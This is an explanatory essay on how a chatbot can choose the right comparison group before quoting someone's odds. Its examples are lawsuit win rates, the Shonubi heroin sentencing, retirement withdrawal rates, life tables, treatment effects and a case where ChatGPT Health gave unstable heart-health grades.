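A chatbot can quote the right figure from the right page and still give someone the wrong odds, because the figure may come from cases that differ from theirs in ways the page doesn't mention. Before quoting any rate, it should check which cases the statistic leaves out, and whether the recorded cases come from a place and time like the user's. The CDC's birth rate for women of 38 to 40, for example, comes from US egg retrievals begun in 2020, so it may not apply as well to a woman starting treatment in Madrid in 2026. Missing cases most distort the odds of winning a lawsuit, while differences in place and time most distort the odds of outliving one's savings.

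### A thousand claims and thirty trials

Suppose that a man whose employer has dismissed him asks a chatbot for his chances if he sues. Suppose too that 1,000 people have filed claims like his, with these results:

| How the claim ended | Claims | Claimants who received money |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides settled | 700 | 700 |
| The claimant dropped it or a judge dismissed it | 270 | 0 |
| It went to trial | 30 | 15 |

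Claimants won 15 of the 30 trials, or half. Of the 1,000 people who filed claims, 71.5% recovered something (700 + 15 = 715), but only 1.5% won at trial. A chatbot could present any of these true figures as "your chances of winning".

If the man is deciding whether to file, 71.5% is the most relevant figure, though it doesn't show how much money he would get, and some settlements barely cover the lawyer's bill. If he has already filed and is deciding whether to refuse an offer, none of the figures is a reliable estimate of his chances. The 50% comes from claimants whose negotiations failed, and they may have had unusual cases. Only 15 of the 300 claimants who didn't settle (5%) recovered anything, but many of the other 285 probably had weak claims. He needs to know how the 700 who settled would have done at trial. No court decided their cases, so the records can't show whether all, some or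 none of them would have won.

Even the 1,000 leave out some disputes, because not everyone with a dispute files a suit. Eisenberg and Farber's *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* models the decision to sue, assuming that individuals differ more than companies do in how readily they sue, and tests the model on more than 200,000 federal civil cases. If most people with poor claims never sue, 71.5% is too high for a man whose claim three lawyers have declined to take.

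The invented settlement rate of 70% is realistic for the United States, where Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* gives a best estimate of about two thirds. In other countries the rate is often 20% or lower. A common mistake is to assume that every case that didn't go to trial settled. In the example, that would give a settlement rate of 97%, because it counts the 270 dropped and dismissed claims as settlements.

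### Which disputes reach a courtroom

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out a theory of why tried cases are unusual. They pictured every dispute as a point on a line, placed according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from what the law requires. On one side of a fixed point the claimant wins, and on the other side the defendant does. Both sides know where the fixed point is, but each can only estimate the position of its own case, with some random error. They go to trial if

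P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

where P₁ is the claimant's estimate of the chance that the claimant will win, P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is what a trial costs the two sides together, S is what settling costs them, and J is the sum at stake.

Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling. The case will reach court only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the claimant believes the case lies exactly on the dividing point, P₁ is 50%. If the employer places it one standard deviation lower, P₂ is 16%. The claimant won't accept less than $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000, and the employer won't pay more than $16,000 + $10,000 = $26,000, so they go to trial.

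Now suppose they disagree by the same distance about a much weaker case, which the claimant places two standard deviations below the dividing point and the employer three. Their estimates are then about 2% and 0.1%, and a gap of only 2 points gives them no reason to pay for a trial. Disagreements therefore lead to trials mainly when the case is close.

Priest and Klein concluded from this that as both sides get better at predicting, only the closest cases reach court, and claimants win half of them. If the two sides have equal amounts at stake, this happens whether the law favours claimants or defendants, and whether most claims are strong or weak. The dismissed man would then learn nothing about his own claim from the win rate at trial.

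Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that tried cases aren't a random sample, but much weaker evidence for the 50% figure. They think the best test is David Studdert and Michelle Mello's study of medical malpractice claims. Experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims and judged whether the doctors had made an error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the rest. This difference can distort a rate. If 600 of 1,000 claims involved an error, for example, 60 of those and 92 of the other 400 would go to trial, so errors would account for 60% of all claims but only 39% of tried ones.

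Another test comes from thirteenth-century England, where private individuals prosecuted crimes and could settle with the accused. Judges later stopped honouring the settlements and asked juries for verdicts in those cases too. Klerman found that the shares of guilty verdicts in settled and unsettled cases differed by more than a factor of two. By contrast, a modern study of contingent-fee cases (in which the lawyer takes a share of the winnings) in New York City found that settlements were almost identical on average to trial awards multiplied by the chance of winning.

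Nearly every study that has tested the 50% prediction has found a different win rate. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) found rates close to 50% only where trials were rare, at around one case in ten. That fits the theory, which predicts 50% when both sides foresee the outcome well and so seldom need a trial. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to this condition because they took a trial rate of 1% to mean that 99% of cases settled.

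A chatbot can't correct a trial win rate by always raising it or always lowering it, because the direction of the bias depends on which side knows more about the case. Suppose doctors know better than their patients whether they made a mistake. Doctors who did will tend to settle, and those who go to trial will mostly have a good defence, so patients will win a smaller share of trials than they would if every claim went to court. When claimants are better informed, the bias runs the other way. Trial win rates still carry some information about the strength of the underlying claims. Job discrimination claimants win less often at trial in recessions, when people who can't find new work are probably more willing to bring weak claims.

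Court statistics also go out of date. In US federal courts, the share of decided cases that plaintiffs won fell from almost 70% in 1985 to just over 30% in 1995. Changes in the kinds of cases people filed seem to explain about 60% of that fall, and the cause of the rest is unclear. A plaintiff who relied on the 1985 figure in 1995 would have put his chances of winning at more than twice that year's rate.

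### Predicting one case

A lawyer who has read the man's file could try to judge his case directly. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial what minimum result they hoped to achieve and how likely they were to achieve it. The outcomes showed that the lawyers had been overconfident. More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated, and asking some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail didn't help.

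The way cases end up at trial may explain part of this. In Priest and Klein's model, disputes go to trial when each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does. Lawyers in those disputes will be too optimistic as a group, even if lawyers in general are not. The finding is therefore a good reason for the man to discount his lawyer's confidence just before a trial, but a weaker reason to discount it at a first meeting.

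Computer programs have predicted court decisions quite accurately, but their accuracy depends heavily on the information they were given. In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model of the US Supreme Court that used only information available before each decision. It predicted 70.2% of outcomes correctly over nearly two centuries of cases, but for the past century it did only about 5% better than a simple guessing rule. The Court also chooses which appeals to hear, so this accuracy doesn't carry over to an ordinary claim against an employer.

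In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their program predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, on cases where guessing would score 50%. But the program used text from the published judgments. A court writes its summary of the facts when it has decided the case or is about to, and it may give more space to the facts that support its decision, so the program may partly have detected decisions the judges had already made. Someone who hasn't filed yet can give a chatbot only his own account, which leaves out whatever the employer will say.

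Both of those programs were much simpler than a chatbot. A language model could also score well without predicting anything, because its training text may include the judgment or news reports about it. A fair test would use claims still undecided when the model's training ended, and would give the model only documents that existed at filing. It would also have to count claims that settled or collapsed. In the constructed example, picking the winner in all 30 trials would not show whether the model could predict what happened to the other 970 claims.

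### Shonubi and the 117 others

Sometimes a court has to decide which group a person belongs with. In December 1991 customs officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown from Nigeria with 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. A jury convicted him of importing that amount, but federal rules tied his sentence to all the heroin he had smuggled, and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that he had made seven earlier trips. Nobody knew how much he had carried on those. Newman (1997) reviewed the rival estimates for the appeal court in *United States v. Shonubi*.

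| Assumption about the seven earlier trips | Heroin over all eight trips |
|---|---|
| Each load matched the last one | 3,419 g |
| Each load was a random draw from those of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport | 75% chance of more than 3,140 g |
| He began with the smallest load among the 117 and increased it in equal steps | 1,930 g |
| He began there and increased it more slowly | 1,479 g |
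| Weinstein's own low estimates, weighted by the chance that he carried heroin on each trip | 2,110 g |

Weinstein first used the top row and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. When the appeal court rejected that sentence, he held a long hearing with statisticians and settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. He added a penalty for obstructing justice and again sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The appeal court overturned this sentence too. It required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had carried, such as his own records or admissions, but the 117 records were evidence of what other people had carried. It ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams, which would have had a range of 78 to 97 months before the obstruction penalty.

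Statistically, the 117 smugglers were a doubtful comparison group because officers had caught all of them, whereas Shonubi had got through on his seven earlier trips. If officers are more likely to catch people with heavier loads, the group's average of 432 grams is too high for undetected trips. Michael Finkelstein, the statistician for the defence, also noted that the 117 were not chosen at random from all smugglers. By contrast, a chemist had estimated the 427.4 grams by weighing the contents of four balloons chosen at random from the 103.

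The philosopher Mark Colyvan, with Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, defended the appeal court in a 2001 article, *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* They stressed that the right class is hard to establish and that statistics about other people are only loosely connected to anything the defendant did. Shonubi worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so he also belonged to a class whose members presumably smuggle almost no heroin. Toll collectors are clearly the wrong basis for estimating his loads, but ruling them out still requires a judgement about relevance. Choosing between beginners and experienced smugglers requires the same kind of judgement, and the answer there is much less obvious.

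Colyvan later judged the case too messy to isolate the problem. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, prefer the lawsuit of Betty Smith, who had an accident involving a bus she couldn't identify and sued the only company that officially ran buses on that street. The company's share of the traffic may misstate the probability that its bus was involved, because the mix of buses may change during the day and some companies may have more accidents than others. If the company ran 80% of the buses over a whole day but only 40% after midnight, then, going by traffic share, a bus in an accident after midnight would more likely belong to someone else. Steele and Colyvan conclude that a probability from one statistical model is a best case that holds only if the model and its reference class suit the question.

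They concede that this applies to all evidence to some degree, including eyewitnesses. It also doesn't follow that a chatbot should refuse to compare people with others. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) treats the appeal court's requirement as a political and moral choice rather than a scientific one, which seems right. A court may have good reasons not to base a longer sentence on what 117 strangers did. But the answer won't be used to punish the man who asks about his own claim, and evidence specific to his future doesn't exist yet, so he is better off with a rate from other people, as long as he knows who they were.

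### Choosing the class with a formula

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposed a more systematic way to choose. Cheng argues that a reference class is a statistical model, and that one can choose between classes as statisticians choose between models. A class that is too broad ignores useful information, like a straight line drawn through points that clearly curve. One that is too narrow treats accidents of the data as if they were patterns. Statisticians have formulas that balance the two dangers, of which the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

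AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the observed results. A lower score is better, so an extra rate is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score. Suppose judges decided 100 claims like the dismissed man's, and claimants won 40.

| Way of dividing the 100 claims | Claims won | AIC |
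|---|---|---|
| One class | 40 of 100 | 136.6 |
| With or without a written contract | 26 of 50 and 14 of 50 | 132.5 |
| Filed in an odd or even month | 22 of 50 and 18 of 50 | 137.9 |

The formula supports using separate rates for people with and without a contract, so a chatbot should quote 52% to a man who has one. It does not support separate rates for each month, because chance could easily produce monthly differences that large. A chatbot could do this calculation whenever a source gives counts as well as percentages.

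Cheng doesn't claim that the method finds the best possible class. It doesn't have to in court, because each party proposes a class that suits its case and the jury only decides which is better. This reasoning applies less well to a chatbot, because its user has no opponent to propose a rival class, and the chatbot would have to propose the unwelcome one itself.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, calls Cheng's approach workable but thinks there is a simpler one, which is to find the facts that make a difference to the outcome and then use the class of people who share all of them. If that class is too small, one has to use broader classes that may conflict, and Franklin admits that this problem remains unsolved. Franklin also points out that the Akaike formula is only one of several respectable options, and that statisticians don't agree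 on why simpler models should predict better.

Other critics, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, argued that even with a formula, the choice of class always comes down to argument and judgement. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts that reference class problems are everywhere but denies that they rule out formal analysis, because a witness can choose a class by judgement and then reason about it mathematically. For personal odds, the more serious limit is that the formula can only compare ways of dividing the recorded cases. If judges decided 100 claims and another 2,300 settled, the AIC will pick the best way of dividing the 100 without showing that the settled claims are missing.

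### One country's market history

For someone asking whether her savings will last, the reliance on past market returns is a bigger problem than unrecorded disputes. In 1994 the American financial planner William Bengen used US market records to work out how much retirees could safely spend, and concluded that clients aged 60 to 65 could usually withdraw about 4% of their savings in the first year. Under this "4% rule", a woman with $500,000 withdraws $20,000 in her first year and then raises that amount each year with inflation, whatever the markets do. The aim is to make the money last at least 30 years.

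In *The safe withdrawal rate*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and colleagues (2025) studied the same question using returns from 38 developed countries. They found that a 65-year-old couple who will accept a 5% chance of running out of money can withdraw only 2.31%, or $11,550 from $500,000. The figure in their 2023 draft was 2.26%, so a chatbot may give either number depending on which version it finds.

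The difference is just as clear when the withdrawal stays at 4% and the odds vary. LeCompte, who summarises investment research, reports on a 2022 version for a couple with 60% of their savings in domestic shares and 40% in bonds. Their chance of ruin was 3.5% when the simulation used US data from 1926 to 2019, and 17.4% when it used data for the 38 countries from 1890 to 2019.

Results for individual countries vary even more. Retirement Researcher's *Does The 4% Rule Work Around The World?* tested the rule on 20 developed markets with records back to 1900. The rule would have failed in more than half of the historical periods in Spain, Germany, France, Italy and Austria, with a failure rate of 76% in Italy. American writers have repeated the 4% rule for three decades, so a chatbot answering from memory may well offer it to a user in Milan who invests in Italian shares and bonds.

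It is harder to say which figure an American should use. She might favour the US record because she lives there and doubts that Italy's experience in the first half of the twentieth century has much to do with her retirement. But the 94 years from 1926 to 2019 contain only three 30-year retirements that don't overlap. The simulation behind the 3.5% creates thousands of artificial histories by joining randomly chosen stretches of real years, but they all come from the same 94. An American retiring in 1926 also had no way of knowing that US markets would do better than most, so choosing the US record because it turned out well is another way of leaving out the failures.

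A chatbot should therefore give her both figures, with the countries and years each is based on. A woman who holds shares from around the world doesn't exactly match either group, because the simulated couple bought only domestic shares.

All these odds also assume that retirees follow a fixed rule, so that someone whose savings have halved keeps withdrawing the same amount, adjusted for inflation, until nothing is left. Most people would cut their spending, which lowers their chance of running out of money. *The 4 Percent Rule Was Never Failproof* argues that flaws in Bengen's data hid failures of the rule even in US history, and that no fixed withdrawal rate tested on the past is reliable.

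### Who lives to 95

A woman who retires at 65 with enough money for 30 years also needs to know how likely she is to live past 95. Insurers and governments estimate this with life tables, which give the share of people at each age who survive to each later age. A general table covers the whole population, while an annuitant table covers people who have bought an annuity, a contract that pays an income for life. People in poor health have little reason to buy one, so annuitants tend to live longer than the general population.

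Suppose 200 of 1,000 people aged 65 buy an annuity. Fifty of the buyers reach 95, as do 80 of the 800 non-buyers. For couples, the last column gives the chance that at least one partner reaches 95. If each partner's chance is p and the two lifespans are independent, this is 1 − (1 − p)².

| People in the table | Chance of reaching 95 | Chance for at least one of a couple |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 13% | 24% |
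| The 200 who bought an annuity | 25% | 44% |
| The 800 who didn't | 10% | 19% |

A couple whose savings will run out when they are 95 would therefore put their risk of outliving the money at 24% using the general table and 44% using the annuitant one. The choice of table should depend on whether they resemble annuity buyers in health and income, not on whether they have bought an annuity, since buying one doesn't lengthen anyone's life. A healthy couple with large savings may be closer to the annuitants even if they would never buy an annuity, and a chatbot that gave them the general rate could lead them to spend too fast.

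The year a table covers also matters. Many published tables are period tables, which combine the death rates of people of every age in a single year. A table for 2020 includes deaths during the first year of the coronavirus pandemic, and it applies that year's death rate for 94-year-olds to a woman who won't be 94 for another three decades. If medicine improves in the meantime, her chance of reaching 95 is higher than the table shows. Actuaries also make cohort tables, which follow people born in the same year and include a forecast of how death rates will change. A cohort table is the better source for a 65-year-old asking how long her money must last, though its figure for age 95 depends on that forecast.

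## Adjusting the rate with facts about the person

Even a rate that transfers well is an average over the whole group, and the person asking may have told the chatbot something that sets her apart from most of its members. If researchers have recorded outcomes among people who share that fact, partial pooling can combine the rate for those people with the group's rate. Often researchers have measured only how closely the fact is linked to the outcome, so the chatbot has to adjust the group's rate itself.

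### Multiplying the odds

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the number of people who have an outcome with the number who don't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If a fact is three times as common among people who have the outcome as among people who don't, it multiplies the odds by three. They become 3 to 9, or 25%. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio, and the rule is Bayes' theorem in another form:

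new odds = old odds × (share of people with the outcome who have the fact / share of people without the outcome who have it)

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have the outcome. The fact is true of 60 of those 100 (60%) and 180 of the other 900 (20%). That makes 240 people, of whom 60, or 25%, have the outcome. The fact is false of 40% of people with the outcome and 80% of those without it, so learning that it is false of someone halves the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18, or about 5%.

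Medical studies often report a relative risk instead, and mistaking one for the other leads to large errors. In this example the relative risk is 25% divided by 5.3%, or 4.75. A chatbot that multiplied the 10% base rate by 4.75 would answer 47.5%, nearly double the correct figure. The relative risk compares people the fact applies to with everyone else, so the chatbot should have multiplied 5.3%, the rate for everyone else. The 10% covers both groups, so it already includes the extra cases.

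### Counting the same fact twice

A second fact with a likelihood ratio of three would raise the odds from 3:9 to 9:9, or a 50% chance. This is correct only if the two facts are independent both among people who have the outcome and among those who don't. In every row of the table, either fact alone gives a 25% chance.

| Relation between the two facts | People with both facts and the outcome | People with both facts but not the outcome | Chance for someone with both |
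|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Largely overlapping | 54 | 135 | 29% |
| Always found together | 60 | 180 | 25% |

High blood pressure and a prescription for blood pressure tablets are largely the same information. If a chatbot counted a fact that triples the odds three times, it would raise a 10% probability to 75%. Long conversations make this likely, because people mention a diagnosis, its symptoms and its treatment separately. A risk calculator mostly avoids double counting because its developers estimated all the weights together from the same patients. A chatbot that takes each multiplier from a different study has no such correction for overlap between the facts.

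A language model can also supply the multipliers. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a method that estimates the effect of each fact separately. The model compares two descriptions that differ only in that fact and gives a probability for each. The software converts the probabilities to log odds, takes the difference, and averages it over several pairs. It then adds the averages for all the facts to the log odds of a base rate, which is equivalent to multiplying odds. The facts must not overlap, so that none is counted twice.

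In one example, the method estimated an 82-year-old woman's chance of a stroke. It started from odds of 1 to 99, a 1% chance, and adjusted them for how she differed from a healthy 40-year-old man. Her age multiplied the odds by 3.2, high blood pressure by 5.2, heart disease by 1.9 and smoking by 2.3, while being female reduced them slightly. Together, these facts raised the estimate to 41%.

The starting rate has to describe the person used for comparison. If someone used the whole population's rate of 5% instead of the healthy man's 1%, the same multipliers would give her 79%. As in the relative-risk example, the population rate already includes the extra cases.

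With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PRISM ranked borrowers by their risk of default better than averaging ten direct answers from the model did (an AUC of 0.65 against 0.53), but it did slightly worse on strokes (0.83 against 0.84). Some of the multipliers look doubtful. A glucose level of 117 multiplied a 29-year-old woman's odds of a stroke by 2.7, while a level of 224 multiplied a 68-year-old man's by only 1.9. Glucose may matter more at some ages than others, but a user shouldn't treat these multipliers as measurements. PRISM does show them, so a doctor can question any that seem wrong.

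### What a treatment does for one patient

People also ask how much a treatment would improve their odds. Trials usually report an average relative effect, such as a 25% reduction in heart attacks. For a patient whose risk is 2% without treatment, that means a fall to 1.5%, so doctors would have to treat 200 such patients to prevent one heart attack. If the risk is 20%, it falls to 15%, and they would have to treat only 20. The general formula is:

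number treated per event avoided = 1 / (risk without treatment × relative reduction)

A trial's average benefit can therefore be wrong for most of its patients. Suppose a treatment cuts every patient's risk by 25%, and that 90% of patients have a 2% risk and the rest have a 20% risk. The average benefit is 0.95 percentage points, but the lower-risk patients gain only 0.5. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010) warned in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* that the average may not represent even a typical patient in the trial.

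Side effects make these differences more important. If the drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients, whatever their heart attack risk, treating 1,000 patients causes 10 serious bleeds. It prevents 50 heart attacks if those patients are high-risk, but only 5 if they are low-risk. If a chatbot's answer includes only the fact that the drug "cuts heart attacks by a quarter", it gives both groups the same reason to take it.

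All these calculations assume that the relative effect is the same for everyone. To check this, *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020), from a panel of 16 experts, recommends sorting a trial's patients by their predicted risk of the outcome and then comparing treatments within each risk group. This is most useful when the treatment works on average, the patients' risks vary widely and the treatment has serious harms or burdens. The panel preferred risk predictions from a model developed on other patients, because a model fitted only to the trial's untreated patients can make the treatment's effect seem to vary with risk when it doesn't.

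The panel was more cautious about searching for characteristics that change the relative effect, such as sex or diabetes. Trials are usually too small to detect such differences reliably, and testing many characteristics will produce some apparent differences by chance. The panel expected well-supported differences to be rare and advised against accepting one on statistical significance alone. A chatbot should likewise apply the average relative effect to the user's risk, and adjust that effect only for a difference that other studies have confirmed.

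*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that cited the statement. Of 31 analyses that sorted patients by risk, 23 reported that the benefit varied. In 13 of those, only the absolute benefit varied, as it would with a constant relative effect. In the other 10, the relative effect seemed to vary too. These proportions may not hold for trials in general, because researchers who expect variation are more likely to look for it and cite the statement. They still suggest that the assumption fails often enough to be worth checking.

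In two trials, surgery for early prostate cancer reduced deaths from the cancer by a similar proportion at every level of risk. For the quarter of current patients at lowest risk, however, this would lower the risk of dying from the cancer by only about 0.2 percentage points over 15 years, or one death avoided for every 500 operations.

Implanted defibrillators reduced deaths among patients with heart failure, but mostly among those in the middle of the risk range. Someone who assumed a constant relative effect would have predicted the largest benefit for the patients at highest risk, many of whom may have been too ill for the device to save.

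Searches for characteristics that change the effect were much less reliable. Selby and colleagues judged only 10 of 31 such claims credible, compared with 20 of the 23 from analyses that sorted patients by risk. Two teams analyzed the same trial of dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. One found three characteristics that seemed to change the drug's effect, and the other found no good evidence of any. A chatbot looking for reasons why a drug should work especially well for the user can easily find a result like the first team's.

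### Trials with one patient

An ordinary trial can't show what a drug did for any one participant, because each person receives only one of the treatments. In a single-patient trial, the same person receives both, several times and in random order. A woman with frequent migraines might take a preventive drug for one month and a placebo for another, without knowing which was which, for a total of six pairs of months. If the drug made no difference, she would have at most a 1 in 64 chance of having fewer migraines on it in all six pairs.

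Her result would be evidence about her own response, which an average can't provide. But it would cover only twelve months, so it makes sense to combine it with the average from larger trials. The method suits stable conditions and treatments whose effects start and wear off quickly. It can't show whether a statin will prevent her first heart attack or whether an operation will cure her. A chatbot also shouldn't treat one good month on a new drug as equivalent to such a trial.

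### The professor with a broken leg

Sometimes there is an unusual fact about a person that no formula includes. The American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular evening. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists have since called such exceptions broken-leg cases.

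Meehl was nonetheless one of the strongest advocates of formulas. In 1996 he and William Grove reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones, mostly in medicine and psychology. The statistical method was clearly better in 64 studies, the experts were better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout call the resulting principle the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": given the same evidence, statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts, and usually more so.

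The experts in many of these studies had information that the formula lacked, but it seldom gave them an advantage. This is true even though the phrase "given the same evidence" seems to leave room for broken legs, which the formula doesn't take into account. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl suggested in 1989 that the extra information seldom helped because experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions.

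Overriding a formula too often can be worse than never overriding it. Suppose a formula predicts 800 of 1,000 ordinary cases correctly and gets another 20 cases wrong because of broken legs. Someone who overrides it in only those 20 cases raises the number of correct predictions from 800 to 820. If the same person also sees exceptions in 100 typical ordinary cases and overrides the formula there, 80 correct predictions become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right. The total falls to 760, which is 40 fewer than the formula gets right on its own.

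The odds rule helps distinguish a broken leg from an ordinary detail. To lower the professor's chance from 90% to 1%, a fact must divide the odds by nearly 900. A mild cold might divide them by three, which would lower his chance only to 75%. Most of what people tell a chatbot about themselves is more like the cold and calls for an adjustment at most. The chatbot should abandon the rate only if the fact is well established, isn't already part of the rate, and has a large effect that is known from other evidence. For a woman asking about natural conception, the removal of both fallopian tubes meets all three conditions, but a healthy diet or a strong feeling that treatment will work does not.

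Language models may be good at finding such facts in long medical records. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* recounts a case described by Amy Gleason, a US health official whose daughter has a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had rejected the daughter because she had ulcerative colitis. After reading her records, ChatGPT Health concluded that she had a different form of colitis, which wouldn't exclude her. If that was right, the stated reason for rejecting her no longer applied, however rarely the trial accepted people with her disease. The trial's doctors could also check the new diagnosis against her records, which they couldn't do with a general impression that she was an unusual patient.

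### An F for heart health

The same product did badly when it had a lot of data but no single decisive fact. In January 2026 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health ten years of data from his Apple Watch, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health from A to F. It gave him an F. Fowler writes in his column, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, that he sent the result to his doctor, who disagreed. The doctor said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade.

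The grade rose to a D after Fowler connected his medical records. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, the kind of instability that repeat-answer tests measure. Anthropic's Claude gave him a C, and its later grades ranged from C to B-. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

A letter grade is also harder to check than a probability. An F doesn't specify an outcome, a period or a comparison group, so no later event could prove it wrong. Fowler had asked for a grade, but a chatbot could instead have used an established calculator to estimate his chance of a heart attack over the next ten years from his age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

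ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol but based much of its assessment on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Laboratories measure it with a treadmill and a mask. The watch estimates it from heart rate during walks and runs and from details such as age and weight. Fowler reports that independent researchers found these estimates 13% too low on average.

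Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, which compared the watch with laboratory measurements in 35 healthy adults. The watch's estimates averaged 45.3 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute, 12% below the laboratory average of 51.5. The watch placed half the participants at least two fitness bands away from the correct one. Lambe and colleagues concluded that the estimates could be useful for studying populations but agreed poorly with the true values for individuals. Most participants were very fit people in their twenties. For the ten who were less fit, the estimates were only 2.4 units too low on average, so the error may be smaller for many users.

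Even a large error in VO2 max shouldn't have produced an F. According to Lambe and colleagues, each additional 3.5 units is associated with an 11% lower risk of death. At that rate, a reading 6.25 units too low would make a 2% risk of death look like about 2.5%. A reading 18 units too low, close to the largest error expected from the study, would make it look like 3.7%. ChatGPT's bigger mistake was therefore giving the reading too much weight, since low fitness is a reason only to adjust a risk based on the standard factors.

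ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a verdict. This measure and the VO2 max estimate both depend on the watch's heart-rate readings, so a model that treated them as independent signs of poor health would count some of the same evidence twice.

Fowler's resting heart rate readings also shifted sharply whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT mistook the shifts for changes in his health. Fitness estimates can also jump when the device changes. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements*, a 2026 test of Google's Pixel Watch 3, found that its fitness estimates were only 0.5 units too low on average. Someone who switched to it from an Apple Watch could therefore appear several units fitter without any change in their body. A chatbot should compare readings from the same device, or at least ask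 when the user changed devices.

In some conversations, ChatGPT forgot Fowler's age and sex and left out recent blood tests that it could access. These omissions may have mattered more than the watch's errors, because age strongly affects the risk of heart disease.

OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wide swings in his grades. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary and that Claude could offer only general context for health data, not a personalised clinical analysis. Apple said it had not worked directly with either company on these products and that it keeps improving its measurements.

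Both AI companies also said their products don't replace doctors or provide diagnoses. That is a weak defence of the grades, because a user who receives an F will reasonably take it as a judgement of his health. The chatbots did refuse to estimate at what age Fowler might die, so they were able to decline a question that couldn't be answered from the data.

OpenAI opened the health feature to adults across the United States on 23 July 2026. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says the new version builds on feedback from early testers. The new version also includes a step where users review and update their health details. That could keep the chatbot from forgetting someone's age or sex, but it wouldn't correct the weight given to a noisy measurement. Fowler tested the earlier version, so his grades don't show how well the current one performs.

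## Giving the spread instead of the average: survival after a cancer diagnosis

People with the same cancer at the same stage can die within weeks or live for decades, so no single length of time is a good answer to "how long do I have?", however carefully a chatbot adjusts it. Medical sources usually give a median, such as eight months, but a patient also needs to know how widely survival times vary around it.

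### A median of eight months

In July 1982 the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer usually associated with asbestos. His doctor told him that the medical literature contained nothing really worth reading. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, first published in 1985, Gould (2013) recounts going to Harvard's medical library anyway and reading that the disease was incurable, with a median survival of eight months after discovery.

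Gould suspected that most people would take this to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months". But a median is the time by which half the group has died, and it doesn't show how much longer the other half live. Suppose nine patients live for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 40 and 120 months. The median is the middle value, 8 months. The mean is almost 24 months because one patient lived for ten years, but seven of the nine died before 24 months. Neither figure would have been a good forecast for most of these patients.

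Survival times usually have this lopsided shape, which statisticians call right-skewed. Nobody can live less than zero months after a diagnosis, so half the deaths in Gould's group had to fall within the first eight months, while the other half could be spread over many years. Gould worked this out before he saw the data, then confirmed that a small share of patients had lived several years beyond the median.

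Gould also asked whether he was likely to be in the longer-lived half. He was young, his doctors had found the cancer relatively early, and he would receive excellent treatment. These facts placed him in a narrower reference class, whose members probably lived longer than average. He also counted his will to live and his ability to read the data without despair, but the evidence that these prolong life is weaker. He believed that patients with a positive attitude tend to live longer. Even if they do, the reason may be that less ill people find it easier to be positive.

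Gould noted that the published figures applied only to conventional treatment, but he was starting an experimental one. According to The Society Pages, he lived another 20 years and died of a different cancer.

### Preparing for the likelier outcome

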